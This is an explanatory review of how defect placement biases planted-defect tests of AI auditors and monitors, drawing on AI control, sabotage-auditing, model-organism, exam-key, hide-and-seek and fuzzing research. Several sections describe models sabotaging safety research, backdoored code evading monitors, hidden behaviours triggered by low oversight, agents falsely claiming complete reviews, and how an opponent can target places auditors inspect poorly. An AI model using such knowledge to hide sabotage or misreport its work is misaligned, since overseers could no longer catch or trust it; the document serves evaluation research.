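# Placement bias in planted-defect tests of AI auditors and monitors

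## What a planted-defect test measures and how placement can distort it

A planted-defect test grades a human or AI reviewer. Evaluators insert known flaws into a computer program, a scientific paper or an AI model, then count how many the reviewer finds. AI safety researchers use these tests because developers want AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, and need to estimate how much the checkers miss. The count depends on both the reviewer's skill and where the evaluators put the flaws, and a single percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

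### Why evaluators plant defects

Evaluators who plant defects know which ones a reviewer should find, so they can measure the share it catches. They can't measure this for natural defects (flaws that arose without anyone planting them for a test) because nobody knows how many a piece of work contains. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI tools that review scientific papers by inserting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. He decided against using human reviews as the standard because their quality varies so much. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30.

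Researchers also plant defects because natural ones can be scarce or hard to collect. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of buggy programs, uses planted bugs because researchers seldom know which code a language model wrote and have little access to private codebases, so they cannot gather the bugs that models produce in ordinary use at scale. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, found almost no conceptual errors behind correct answers in its labelled data, so it planted 60, along with 60 one-digit errors. The problem is worse for misbehaviour in AI models because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, the truth about a naturally misaligned model is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control.

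The designer is whoever decides what flaw to plant and where. This can be a person, an AI model or both; Litvak worked with Anthropic's model Claude. The reviewer being tested is either an auditor, which investigates a whole model or body of work, or a monitor, which scores single outputs or actions for suspicion. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the auditor is an AI agent that questions a language model over many turns and then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026), the monitor is a Claude model that reads one program at a time and rates it from 0 to 100. Some of those programs contained a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets a program pass its tests but makes it give a false result on one particular input chosen by the attacker. That input is the trigger, a term that covers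 any input or condition that switches a backdoor on.

To test detection methods on a flaw in a model rather than a program, researchers train a model to have a known flaw and call it a model organism. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained one to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They also state the assumption behind this practice, that such models resemble deployed ones closely enough for the results to carry over.

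*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher carried out ten research projects honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five human auditors, with AI assistance and 90 minutes per project, estimated the probability that each project they saw was sabotaged. The honest projects contained decoys, which are harmless oddities that look like defects, whether someone planted them or just left them in. These decoys were leftovers from debugging and messy false starts, and auditors had instructions to disregard them. The auditors still gave a probability above one half in 17 of 49 audits of honest work, though the data do not show which oddities made them suspicious.

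Researchers usually summarize such ratings with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Shenoy's auditors reached 0.59, with an uncertainty interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance.

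### Places and the arithmetic of placement

The "place" where a defect sits can mean four things. It can be a part of a program, such as the first or last function in a file. It can be a kind of behaviour. AuditBench has 14 of these, including flattery, self-promotion and secret geopolitical loyalties. It can be a triggering condition. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five model organisms that misbehave only when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, implies low oversight. It can also be a region of a model's internals. Wang and colleagues checked whether activations in the middle layer, the numbers a network computes as it reads, differed from the original model's in a way that revealed the trained behaviour. A defect usually has a place in several of these senses at once, so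 a set of fifty different behaviours can still be narrow if they all share one sort of trigger.

Placement bias is a systematic difference between where designers plant defects and where the defects of interest would lie. Its effect on a score is simple to write down. Let qᵢ be the share of planted defects that the designers put in place i, and dᵢ the share of the defects in that place that the auditor finds. Then:

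measured detection rate = Σ qᵢ × dᵢ

with the sum running over all places. Suppose there are three.

| Place | Detection rate (d) | Designers' share (q) | Natural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the same abilities in each case, the auditor catches 75% of the defects in the designers' test (0.63 + 0.10 + 0.02), 43% of natural defects (0.18 + 0.15 + 0.10), and 20% of the defects hidden by an opponent who always uses place C.

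If pᵢ stands for the natural share, the error in the test is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × dᵢ, which is 32 percentage points here. When the auditor is equally good everywhere, the error is zero for any placement, because both sets of shares add up to one. Error can arise when designers plant more than the natural share of defects in places where detection is unusually high or unusually low. Readers can't tell from the total score whether this has happened, because an auditor with a detection rate of 0.75 in every place would also score 75%, and would keep that rate in use. Spreading the defects evenly isn't neutral either. Planting a third of them in each place gives a score of 53%, which matches neither the natural rate nor the worst case.

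Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a clinical study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice, and *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* traces the idea to their paper. A test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) can differ with how severe the disease is and even, as *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* notes, with the disease's location in the body. This variation corresponds to differences among the dᵢ and is not a fault in the test. It misleads only when someone assumes that a sensitivity measured on one mix of patients holds for another.

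### Three routes to a misleading score

A score can mislead because some places are easier to inspect than others, because the auditor searches first where test designers tend to plant defects, or because planting a defect leaves traces. All three problems can occur in the same test, but they need different fixes.

The cleanest evidence on ease of inspection comes from moving the same bug to different positions in a file. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved the vulnerable lines of three common types of security flaw through files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters in 500-character steps, so that every position was equally common. Six language models of the GPT-4 generation missed the flaws more often toward the end of the longer files, and their wrong guesses were concentrated in the first 6,000 characters of those files.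 By contrast, *SoK* (2025), which examined detection within single functions, found no significant effect of position. The results are compatible, since the average function in Sovrano and colleagues' data is less than 1,500 characters long, and the wrong guesses in their shorter files were spread roughly evenly.

Detection seems to vary more with the kind of defect than with its position. With only ordinary chat access, AuditBench's agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a planted habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' sabotaged projects, all five human auditors at least partly identified a badly chosen training setting, but none identified the other two major flaws, both experimental design choices. A slip by the saboteur late in the project had pointed to the bad setting, so the flaws' location explains only part of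 that difference. Of the 100 errors in Litvak's test, seven were caught by no system, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper.

Detection rates depend on the combination of auditor and place, so the same placement can favour one system and penalise another. The commercial tool Refine.ink did best of the systems Litvak tested on methodological design and statistical errors, but was among the weakest on causal inference and incomplete reporting. Severity also matters within each place. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system detected blatant versions of most error types more often than subtle ones, so a designer who plants blatant errors in a difficult place can make it look easy.

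The auditor's search order can raise a score even when all places are equally easy to inspect. Suppose a codebase has ten places and one planted defect, and the auditor has time to inspect three places and never misses a defect in a place it inspects. If designers are equally likely to choose any of the ten places, the auditor finds 30% of defects on average. If they put 60% of their defects in the three places the auditor inspects first, it finds 60%. The extra 30 percentage points come from the designers and the auditor sharing the same expectations about where bugs occur, and natural defects may not follow the same pattern.

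A prior-only baseline would measure how often an auditor could guess where a defect was planted. It is the score of a guesser who knows the kind of test but never sees the item under test. In the ten-place example, a guesser who names the three favourite places is right 60% of the time. No published study appears to have measured this directly. The closest work is a classifier that Debsarkar and Nahata built for a collection of backdoored and honest programs, though it predicts only whether a program has a backdoor, not where the backdoor is. It uses three facts about the programming problem (difficulty, number of test cases and length of the statement) and none of the code, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.766 and outranked 20 of 24 published monitors.

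The available evidence on shared search order is therefore indirect. Shenoy and colleagues instructed their AI auditors, among other things, to take the saboteur's role first, write three sabotage plans, and then look for exactly those. This is sensible practice, and it works best when the auditor and the designer think alike. Their human auditors were also told the correct answer after each audit and could have learned the habits of the single saboteur, but they did not visibly improve with practice.

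Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that AI agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the reviews they were asked to carry out. Smyth and colleagues point out that an agent that reads only part of the material may still cover everything relevant. This will happen more often if the designers planted the defects where the agent chose to look. In their study, though, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

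A stronger hint comes from software that turns plain-language questions into database queries. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a test with eight kinds of planted error, all from a checklist. Fixed rules stopped every planted error of the four kinds they covered, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70 to 90% of the others. The overall score stopped 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system produced by itself. The designer and the checker worked from the same list, so their expectations were about as close as they could be. The results don't show whether the real errors fell outside the list or were subtler examples of what was on it.

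Planting can also leave marks that make a planted defect easier to find than a natural defect in the same place. The detection rate for that place is then too high, and reweighting the places to match natural defects would not correct the error. Some marks are crude, and *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples of AI-planted bugs whose variable names or comments reveal the bug. Other marks are stylistic. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that an AI model had inserted into scientific papers. They judged that 34% did not cohere with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. All the review systems in that study did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Marks could explain this difference, but the real mistakes may also have been harder to find.

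Training can also leave traces inside a model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared 61 model organisms built with seven techniques and found that the training method strongly affected how easily researchers could read the planted behaviour from a model's internals.

### Natural rate or worst case

Planted-defect tests can also understate how well a system performs. If the designers in the three-place example had put 10% of their defects in A, 20% in B and 70% in C, the score would have been 33%, ten points below the natural rate. Designers have a motive to make their tests hard, since a test that every system passes is of no use to them. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately, so he revised them over several rounds, partly by deleting text, until they were hard enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the bugs that paid contractors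 inserted into programs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than bugs from ordinary model output. The comparison is a little unfair because a person had already caught the ordinary bugs, and a sample of natural defects has its own placement bias when it contains only those that somebody happened to notice.

Whether a placement is biased therefore depends on the question the test is meant to answer. One question is what share of the flaws that arise in ordinary use an auditor would catch. To measure this natural rate, a test should copy the natural distribution of flaws, which is often unknown. Litvak spread his errors evenly over categories and calls the unknown mix of errors in real papers the most important limitation of his benchmark. The other question is what an auditor would catch in the worst case, where an opponent chooses the place. The answer is the lowest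 dᵢ, 20% in the example, regardless of the natural distribution. A test that answers one question well will usually answer the other badly. The natural rate is the relevant figure for careless mistakes in AI-written code, while the worst case, or something near it, is the relevant figure for deliberate sabotage by a model.

How well an opponent can target weak places depends on how well it can identify them. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the saboteur rated each attack for ease of detection before seeing any audit, and the ratings correlated moderately (0.53) with what human auditors later found. Across all the rated attacks, the human auditors earned 24.7% of the available credit for identifying flaws, and nine AI auditors averaged 27.0%. On the two attacks the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch, both figures were zero. The human auditors' general suspicion did not drop in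 the same way. Their AUROC was 0.75 on those two attacks and 0.59 overall, though two attacks are far too few to estimate either measure reliably.

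## How people choose hiding places: exam answer keys and hide-and-seek experiments

Nobody has measured a prior-only baseline for planted defects, but researchers have measured something close to it with exam questions and with treasure hidden in boxes. In both cases, one person picks a place and hopes another person will fail to guess it.

### Middle answers and balanced keys

*Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that people writing a single multiple-choice question prefer to put the correct answer in a middle position rather than at an end, by up to 3 or 4 to 1. People who guess at answers have much the same preference. With four options, a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 puts 75 to 80% of the correct answers in the two middle positions. If those positions share them equally, a guesser who always picks the second option without reading the question is right 38 to 40% of the time instead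 of 25%, which is a prior-only baseline. A guesser who doesn't know the writer's habits but shares them would be right 31 to 34% of the time.

The preference is weaker in real exams, where about 55% of wrong answers on a typical four-option test fall in the two central positions. The journal version, *Guess where* (2003), also reports that questions are easier when the correct answer is in a middle position, and that they separate strong students from weak ones less well.

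Writers are barely aware of this habit, and professional test producers correct for it by "balancing" the answer key. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) describes the rules that Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation once kept secret. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each position had to hold between four and nine correct answers. No more than three correct answers in a row could share a position, and no position could go unused for about a dozen questions. Only about 17% of randomly generated keys satisfy these rules and another requiring a few short runs.

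The same habits show up in the SAT, the American college admission test. Bar-Hillel and Attali examined ten real SATs with 1,280 questions and found no runs of more than three correct answers in the same position, although chance would produce about seven such runs. In the five-option sections, the correct answer was in the same position as the previous one 16% of the time, compared with an expected 20%.

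A test taker can exploit this with what Bar-Hillel and Attali call the Underdog strategy:

1. Answer every question in the section that you can.
2. Count how often each position appears among your answers.
3. Give the rarest position as the answer to all the remaining questions.

They simulated 10,000 test takers at each of nine levels of knowledge. Guesses made this way were right 22 to 33% of the time, compared with just over 20% for random guesses. The strategy worked best for test takers who already knew most of the answers, and in short sections, where the best-informed test takers guessed right 38% of the time. The strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score, about 1.5 times the estimated effect of coaching.

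If an answer key is random, so that each correct answer is equally likely to be in any of k positions regardless of the other answers, every guessing strategy is right with probability 1/k. The Israeli institute switched to random keys in 1999 because of this work. It could then publish its policy, since knowing it doesn't help anyone guess.

Planted-defect tests can have the same weakness. Litvak balanced his errors by spreading them evenly over categories. An auditor that knew this rule could check which categories of error it had already found and search for the missing ones, and the best auditors would gain the most per remaining error. Only an auditor that knew the rule could benefit from it, so the risk grows once a benchmark and its design are public.

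### Treasure in four boxes

In hide-and-seek experiments, the hider decides only where to hide something. In the best-known version, from Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller's *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games* (1997), one player hides a treasure in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. The other player opens one box and keeps the treasure if it is there. Both players know the layout, and neither sees the other's choice.

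Game theory makes a definite prediction. In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both choose each box with probability one quarter. If the hider favoured a box the seeker would open it, and if the seeker favoured a box the hider would avoid it. The seeker therefore wins 25% of the time. The players did something else:

| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
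| Equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Hiders (53 people) | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers (62 people) | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

Both groups avoided the ends and chose the third box most often. Multiplying the two groups' shares for each box and adding the results gives seekers an expected success rate of 32%. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, call it a puzzle that hiders let seekers win this often when they could have held them to 25%. A seeker who knew the hiders' habits could win 40% of the time by always opening the third box. If allowed to open both middle boxes, that seeker would win 76% of the time instead of 50%.

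Crawford and Iriberri collected six versions of the game, with the odd label in different positions or with the numbers 1 to 4 in place of letters. The same calculation gives 27 to 32% across the six, so the earlier 32% is at the top of the range. In the pooled data, from 624 hiders and 560 seekers, it gives 28%, and a seeker who always opened the favourite box would win 37% of the time. In two of the versions the hidden object was a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid, which swaps the two players' aims. Their choices swapped too, so the seekers' advantage doesn't come from moving second.

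### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller thought their players were naive, with both sides avoiding the ends without working out what the other side would do. Crawford and Iriberri argue that the players did think strategically, but only for a few steps. In their "level-k" model, k is the number of steps. An imaginary level-0 player is drawn to whatever stands out, here the two end boxes and the box marked B. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. The table gives the version that fits best, in which the ends attract level 0 more than B does.

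| Level | Estimated share of players | Hider chooses | Seeker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | third box | either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or third box | third box |
| 3 | 24% | anything but the third box | B or third box |
| 4 | 25% | either end | anything but the third box |

Players who are indifferent between boxes pick among them at random. The model then predicts that 35% of hiders (all of level 1 and half of level 2) and 44% of seekers (all of level 2 and half of level 3) choose the third box. In the pooled data, 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose it. The model explains why the third box is popular, and why it is more popular among seekers, while assuming that hiders and seekers think in the same way.

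A rival explanation is that both sides play an equilibrium, but of a game with slightly different payoffs. Seekers get a little extra satisfaction from opening a box that stands out, and hiders feel a little reluctant to use one. If the two feelings are equally strong, the model wrongly predicts that hiders and seekers choose the third box equally often. If their strengths can differ, the model fits the data slightly better than level-k does, but the hiders' feeling has to be nearly twice as strong as the seekers', and nobody has a theory of why.

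Crawford and Iriberri prefer level-k because they find its assumptions more plausible and because it needs no unexplained difference between hiders and seekers. They also show that it predicted first moves well in a different experiment, Barry O'Neill's card game, where the rival model did poorly. But Heap, Rojo-Arjona and Sugden criticised level-k in 2014 for failing to carry over to other games, and Crawford replied in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018).

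Telling designers to think about the auditor should help if the players were merely naive, but if the level-k account is right, it may only lead designers to another predictable place. A designer who avoids the obvious function and picks an unremarkable one reasons like a level-1 hider. Shenoy and colleagues told their AI auditors to write sabotage plans before searching for sabotage, and an auditor that does this well reasons like a level-2 seeker.

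### Hiding in a room

People hide objects in predictable places, but seekers don't always look there. Legge, Spetch and colleagues (2012), in *Not All Locations Are Created Equal*, had students hide three objects under floor tiles, with more than 70 to choose from, and search for objects someone else had hidden. They tested 102 students in a real room and 933 in virtual ones. Neither hiding nor searching was random, but students chose the middle of the room more often when hiding, and the corners and edges more often when searching.

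The students probably chose carefully. *A Game of Hide and Seek* recounts that participants in an earlier nine-place version of the task described choosing places that would be hard for others to find. Legge and colleagues suggest that their searchers may have "overthought" where other people hide things. A dark corner attracted searchers in one experiment but had no significant effect on hiders. Hiders avoided tiles near a window, but searchers didn't.

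An auditor who searches the corners of a room when the designer hides defects in the middle could therefore do worse than if the defects were placed at random. Data on past hiding places would help the auditor, who could use it instead of relying on instinct.

### Language models as hiders

Language models now plant many of the defects in these tests, and their arbitrary choices are often more lopsided than people's. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) asked a model 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they forbade 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of cases. People also favour 7, but less strongly. In surveys that Ansari (2026) cites in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose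 it when asked for a number from 0 to 9.

Ansari computed the exact probability that 18 families of open models assign to each number when choosing from a range. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant, made the choices less uniform in all 15 families where he could compare before and after. The tuned models almost never chose the first or last number in the range and mostly avoided multiples of ten. For ranges larger than 1 to 10, no number was the favourite of even half the tuned models, so an auditor trying to exploit a favourite would need to know which model planted the defect, or be a copy of it.

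Picking a number is very different from choosing a place in a program. Placing the correct answer in an exam question is a little closer, because the position is a by-product of a larger writing task. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, put the correct answer in option B or C around 80% of the time, which matches the upper end of the human ratio. The favourite position depends on the model family. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, tested ten language models and found that Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C, while nearly all of them underused D. Asking for an even spread helped reasoning models most, while smaller models still struggled. But a balanced key has the weakness that the Underdog strategy exploits.

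*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested versions of the 2024 model Llama 3.1 as hiders in hide-and-seek. The seeker was a program that read the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A perfectly random hider would lose about 14% of rounds. The versions without assistant training lost 25 to 33%, and those with it lost 47 to 78%. A real auditor would have that much information only if it could run the same model with the same prompt, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an expected result.

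Newer models have the same problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on matching pennies, which is hide-and-seek with two places. When the payoffs favored neither option, every model in the seeker's role reasoned about the choice and then took the option listed first at least 96% of the time. Because Foster varied the order of the options, each was still chosen about half the time overall. AI-planted bugs could also look evenly spread even though anyone who knew the prompts could predict where each one was.

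The models often work out the right strategy but don't follow it. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium odds and then argued for one option anyway. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had reported the same problem in earlier models.

A random-number tool brings models' choices much closer to the intended odds, provided they use it. When Foster told the models which odds to follow and gave them the tool, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, where they had to choose their own odds, Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of decisions with unequal payoffs, and an opponent could still exploit four of the six models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own generator may fix the seed, the number that determines the generator's whole output, as programmers often do. If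 the model instead picks a new seed each time, its preference for certain numbers biases the seed and therefore the output.

### From students to expert designers

Most of the human hiders were students making a single choice for little or no money. Higher stakes alone don't seem to make people less predictable, since the SAT affects college admission and its producers still made their answer keys predictable by balancing them. *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, by Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, treats test-making as a case study of intelligent professionals who adopt inferior practices despite high stakes and time to deliberate. The test makers' procedures did remove the large bias toward the middle, but introduced a smaller bias.

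Practice with quick feedback may help more. Foster cites studies in which professional tennis players and football penalty takers come closer to equilibrium than laboratory subjects do. Those players face the same choice repeatedly, against opponents who exploit predictable choices, and they see each result at once. By contrast, a designer of a planted-defect test may publish one set of defects and learn only how many each auditor found. Litvak did get feedback, and revised the errors he had planted when models caught them too easily. Such feedback shows a designer what current auditors miss, which makes a test harder but can create a new pattern.

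Expert designers also have to consider that some places in a program are harder to inspect than others, whereas the boxes in the game differ only in label and position. A sensible opponent should use the harder places more. Suppose the auditor has time to inspect only one of the three places from the previous section, which have detection rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. In equilibrium, the probability that the hider uses a place, multiplied by its detection rate, must be the same for all three. Otherwise the auditor would do better by always inspecting the place where this product is highest. The hider therefore uses the places 13.7%, 24.7% and 61.6% of the time, and the auditor finds the defect 12% of the time wherever it looks. If the hider used each place equally often, the auditor would always inspect the first and succeed 30% of the time. Experts who favour certain places may therefore be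 playing well, and their uneven choices alone don't prove a bias.

When a team of human experts plants bugs, their different placement habits may partly cancel out. A single AI model that plants thousands of bugs from similar prompts can repeat the same habits throughout, and an auditor built on the same model may share them.

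## Bugs inserted into software to test fuzzers, code reviewers and repair agents

Software engineers began planting bugs in programs in the 1970s to estimate how many natural bugs the programs still contained. The method works only if testers find planted and natural bugs equally easily.

### Error seeding

Harlan Mills's error seeding method resembles the way ecologists count fish by tagging some and checking how many in a later catch carry tags. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) describes the method as inserting known errors into a program at random, then testing for inserted and natural errors together.

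Call the number of seeded errors S and the number of those that testing finds s. Testing also finds n natural errors, out of an unknown total N. If it catches the same share of both kinds, then n/N = s/S, and therefore:

N = n ÷ (s/S)

Suppose an engineer seeds 20 errors, and testing finds 15 of them (75%) along with 30 natural errors. Applying that rate to the natural errors gives an estimated total of 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40, of which 10 remain. But if testing catches only 30% of natural errors, the total is 100, and 70 remain.

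The estimate equals the true number of natural defects times their detection rate, divided by the detection rate for planted defects. In the three-place example from the first section, the auditor caught 75% of planted defects and 43% of natural ones, so a program with 100 natural defects would get an estimate of 57. Planting defects at random doesn't solve the problem unless natural defects are also spread at random. In the same example, spreading the planted defects evenly over the three places still gives an estimate of 81.

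Seeding more errors doesn't help either, because it only narrows the range of estimates around the wrong total. With 15 of 20 found, the true detection rate for seeded errors could plausibly be from 53 to 89%, which gives totals from 34 to 56, far below the true total of 100 in the example. Duran and Wiorkowski showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for such estimates. The limits allow for luck in which errors testing finds, but not for a difference between seeded and real errors.

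Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, checked the assumptions behind error seeding. According to a summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, they took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one seeded error. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed.

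Some seeded errors were extremely hard to find and others were not, and natural errors varied in the same way. In the summary, this counts as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult. But Mills's estimate depends on their having similar average detection rates, and two groups of errors can both range from easy to very hard and still have different averages. Errors of the same type also differed in difficulty, so an engineer can't make seeded errors representative just by copying the natural mix of types. Occasionally a seeded error corrected a natural one.

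### Bugs for fuzzers

A fuzzer is a program that looks for crashes in another program by feeding it many unusual inputs. To compare fuzzers, researchers need programs with known bugs, but public bug reports are often too vague to tell whether a fuzzer has found the same bug again. Reported bugs may also favour fuzzers that resemble the ones that first found them. Several groups have therefore built tools that insert bugs automatically.

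Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets with inserted bugs, using 733,000 hours of processor time. Most of the bugs came from a tool called LAVA, which works in four steps:

1. Run the program on a sample input and record the path it takes through the code.
2. Find parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses.
3. At points along the path, insert a memory error that occurs only when those parts of the input hold a particular value.
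4. Check that the error can be triggered and that ordinary inputs don't cause a crash.

LAVA can't insert a bug in code that the sample input never reaches. A tool that inserts bugs anywhere in the program avoids this limit, but it can't determine whether any input would trigger them. Designers of these tools therefore have to choose between covering the whole program and being certain that each bug can be triggered.

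Bundt and colleagues measured how far this limit shaped placement. They defined a program's "main path" as the steps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs that also had known natural bugs, 172 of 204 inserted bugs were at most one step away from the main path. These included all the inserted bugs in `file`, a tool that identifies file types. The team also examined two natural bugs in `file` by hand and found that, to reach either one, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions that weren't on the main path.

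This directly compares where inserted and natural bugs lie, but it includes only two natural bugs. Fuzzers had been testing `file` for years, so developers had probably fixed the natural bugs near its main path. The comparison is therefore most relevant to heavily tested software, and newly written code may have many more natural bugs that are easy to reach.

In the same three programs, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 inserted bugs and none of at least 50 publicly reported natural ones. Distance from the main path explains only part of this gap. Most of the natural bugs show up only with a memory checker that the experiments didn't use, and all 17 that the team examined in the network tool tcpdump need command-line options that weren't switched on. Zero therefore isn't a fair detection rate for natural bugs. In a later experiment that Bundt and colleagues mention, improved versions of two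 fuzzers found three of the four known natural bugs in the program `file`, but only in some runs and never more than one per 24-hour run.

The inserted bugs also had telltale features. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 inserted bugs without help. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants that appear in the compiled program, it found 655. Most LAVA bugs trigger only when the input contains a particular value, and that value is on the list. Natural bugs more often depend on a calculation over several parts of the input, so the list would probably help much less with them. Later versions of LAVA used more complicated conditions, but fuzzers could often reduce them to simple ones.

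Bundt and colleagues call such differences a "realism gap". The gap also includes machine-made variable names and data flows that don't fit the rest of the program, and it lets developers tune a fuzzer to the benchmark. They still consider inserted bugs useful for comparing fuzzers. QSYM, which combines random changes to the input with a solver that computes inputs that reach new code, found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 newer targets. But that ranking mainly concerns bugs close to the main path, and another fuzzer might do better on bugs further from it.

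They recommend placing bugs further from commonly executed code, and explain why this is difficult. To put a bug there and know that it can be triggered, the injector must find an input that reaches it. Some fuzzers use the same methods to find inputs. The bugs would then lie where those methods work, which could favour those fuzzers.

### Bugs for code reviewers

For the 2024 study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors had access to a critic model, so they could see which bugs it missed. They were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The study compared the inserted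 bugs with bugs that people had already flagged in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time. On the already detected bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

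The preference rate compares a critic with a person, and people found the detected bugs easier, so the critics' smaller lead on those bugs doesn't mean that the critics were worse at finding them.

Most of CriticGPT's training data contained bugs inserted by contractors. Compared with ChatGPT, the basic version of CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and OpenAI found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A test made of more bugs from the same contractors would hardly reveal this, since it would rarely contain those types. Even so, critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug.

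OpenAI also trained classifiers to detect tampered code, as a check for obvious marks of editing. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, but it's hard to know whether the larger ones detected signs of editing or the bugs themselves.

OpenAI also ran the critic, without planting any bugs, on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that it had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. These flaws were natural and a person had missed them, so they are closer to the defects that matter in use. But the experiment can't measure a detection rate, and most of the answers weren't code.

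*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation and suggests training models to insert the bugs instead.

### An AI agent that chooses the places

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, used an AI agent to insert bugs into machine-learning projects, then tested whether other agents could repair them. This agent, the injector, gets a working project but no list of bug types. It explores the files and makes damaging changes wherever they seem to fit, from data loading to evaluation. The researchers control only the amount of change, by setting how many files, lines and separate blocks of code the injector must alter.

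There are 6,674 buggy versions of 222 projects, with almost 260,000 lines of inserted code, far more than contractors could produce by hand. The benchmark uses 22 of the projects, each built for a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Each project comes in versions with 1, 5, 10 and roughly 50 bugs.

A script checks every set of changes by running the project. The run must either crash or score worse than the original by more than three standard deviations of run-to-run variation, or by at least 10% if nobody has measured that variation. If the changes fail the check, the injector gets diagnostic feedback and can try again, up to five times.

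A set of changes can mix real bugs with harmless edits, so another agent then sorts them. It undoes edits until the original score returns, and applies each edit alone to the clean project to measure its effect. In the initial pool of 364 edits, 97 made no material difference to the final test score. Wu and colleagues call an edit a decoy if it changes no score except possibly the project's own validation score, and they removed nearly all the decoys from the benchmark.

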